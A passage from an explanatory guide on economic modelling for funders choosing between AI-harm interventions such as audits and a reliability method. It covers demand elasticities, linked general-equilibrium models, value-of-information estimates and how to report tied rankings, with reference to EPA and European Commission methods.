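General-equilibrium models usually combine many products into broad sectors. SAGE, EPA's model of the United States, has 23 representative firms in each region, with more detail in manufacturing and energy. A model with so few sectors might combine AI services with ordinary software and telecommunications. Demand for the whole group would probably respond less to price than demand for AI services alone, because customers can switch from AI services to other products in the group.

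Suppose that, for this reason, the model used an elasticity of 0.8 when the right figure was 3. With a quarter of use relocating, the model would put the reliability method ahead of audits, by $7.0 billion to $5.9 billion. The funder would choose the reliability method and lose $2.1 billion a year compared with audits. A single-market model with a good estimate of the elasticity would have correctly ranked audits first.

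Estimates for a single product also vary. The EPA cites research that found the elasticity of demand for American electricity ranged from about −0.04 to −0.31 in the short run, depending on the region, and from about −0.05 to almost −0.6 in the long run. An analyst who borrows an elasticity should therefore check that it comes from a similar market and covers a similar length of time.

The EPA Science Advisory Board identified other weaknesses in these models. Few handle temporary unemployment well, and most don't connect people's risk of death to their budgets and behaviour. Several descriptions of how people behave may fit the historical record equally well. Highly detailed models can be so complex that outsiders can't tell what produces the results. The board still recommended that EPA begin using these models for air regulations, alongside its existing methods.

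An analyst can reduce the loss of detail by linking two models. A detailed model of AI services estimates how providers would respond to an audit rule and what complying would cost them. The economy-wide model uses those costs to calculate new wages and prices, which the analyst feeds back into the detailed model. The analyst runs the two in turn until the results stop changing. According to EPA, the models may start from different forecasts and elasticities, and analysts often lack the data to divide compliance costs between labour, equipment and materials. The link can therefore introduce errors that neither model had alone.

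EPA also recommends trying a small general-equilibrium model first. If wages or taxes can't reverse the ranking in that model, even under assumptions that favor a reversal, a larger model would mostly refine numbers that don't affect the choice.

### Choosing what to research first

The funder should pay no more for better information than the potential gain from having it. Suppose that, in the comparison of audits and the reliability method, existing harm is between $10 billion and $50 billion, relocation is between zero and 50 per cent, and the elasticity is between 1 and 3. All values within each range are equally likely, and the three are independent. On average, audits then lead by about $0.7 billion a year, so a funder with no more information should choose them.

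Learning the relocation rate would change that choice only if the rate were above about 33 per cent. The chance of this is about 35 per cent, and switching to the reliability method would then gain an average of $0.77 billion a year. The expected gain from learning the rate is therefore $0.27 billion a year.

| What the funder learns (illustrative) | When the reliability method becomes the better choice | Chance | Expected gain per year |
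|---|---|---|---|
| Existing external harm | Below $27 billion | 43 per cent | $0.84 billion |
| Share of use that relocates | Above 33 per cent | 35 per cent | $0.27 billion |
| Elasticity of demand | Below 1.5 | 27 per cent | $0.11 billion |

The funder should estimate existing harm first, and a larger economic model would help little with that. Those estimates have to come from incident records, experiments and expert judgement. Estimating relocation also requires separate evidence, such as customers' contracts and how they responded to earlier rules. A general-equilibrium model would help most with the elasticity, which is the least valuable of the three to learn.

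These gains assume perfect information, so the funder should pay less for a study that only narrows a range. They also depend on the size of the market. If customers spent $100 million a year on these services instead of $100 billion, and harm were proportionally smaller, learning the exact harm would be worth about $840,000 a year. A $5 million study wouldn't recover its cost within five years. Studies also take time. The European Commission warns that modelling may take several months, and that developing a new model takes much longer. The Commission now uses models more often, in 25 to 30 per cent of its impact assessments from 2015 onwards, compared with 16 per cent over 2003–2018 as a whole.

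The European Commission illustrates a related method with a hypothetical chemical plant. Analysts run an accident model several thousand times and find, with 95 per cent confidence, that an accident would cost between €2 billion and €20 billion. The amount of flammable material on the site explains 38 per cent of the variation in cost, more than any other input, so better data on it would narrow the estimate most. A funder choosing between projects should also test whether changing each input changes the ranking, because an input such as the size of a shared market can cause a lot of variation without affecting the order.

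### Reporting ties

Some ties will remain after the affordable research is complete. With existing harm fixed at $30 billion and the same ranges for relocation and elasticity, audits rank first in about 65 per cent of cases. A numbered list with audits first and the reliability method second would hide how often that order is reversed.

Suppose the funder also considers a shared database of faults, worth between $1 billion and $3 billion a year. Across those same ranges, audits are worth at least $3.8 billion and the reliability method at least $4.3 billion. The funder can therefore report audits and the reliability method as tied for first and the database as third. It should also publish the values at which the tie breaks, so that anyone with better evidence on relocation can update the ranking without rebuilding the model.

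One option can be better than another in every run of the model even when the ranges of their estimated benefits overlap. For example, one option's benefit could range from $2 billion to $10 billion and the other's from $3 billion to $11 billion, with the second always $1 billion ahead because both depend on the same uncertain level of harm. The analyst should calculate the difference between the options in each run and count how often each comes out ahead.

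The European Commission illustrates the reporting of ranges with research on biofuels. Growing crops for fuel can push food production onto other land, and clearing that land releases greenhouse gases. For each crop, the analysts ran a model many times with different assumptions and reported the spread of emissions as well as a central estimate. Central estimates alone would have made the differences between crops look more certain than they were.

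Random draws can't settle disagreements about the question itself, such as whether to count people abroad or whether a model of gradual harm can represent a catastrophe. The European Commission recommends examining such choices openly and avoiding numbers that give false confidence. A funder can publish a separate ranking for each choice, as it would for different discount rates.

Within a tied group, the funder can use considerations the calculation left out. In the example, audits have the higher average benefit and reduce harm in every case within the ranges, while the reliability method raises total harm once the elasticity exceeds about 2.2. A funder most worried about making matters worse would choose audits. One that doubts governments will enforce an audit requirement might prefer the reliability method, which providers would adopt to save money. If a small trial of audits could show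 how many customers leave, the funder could pay for the trial first and delay the larger grant.
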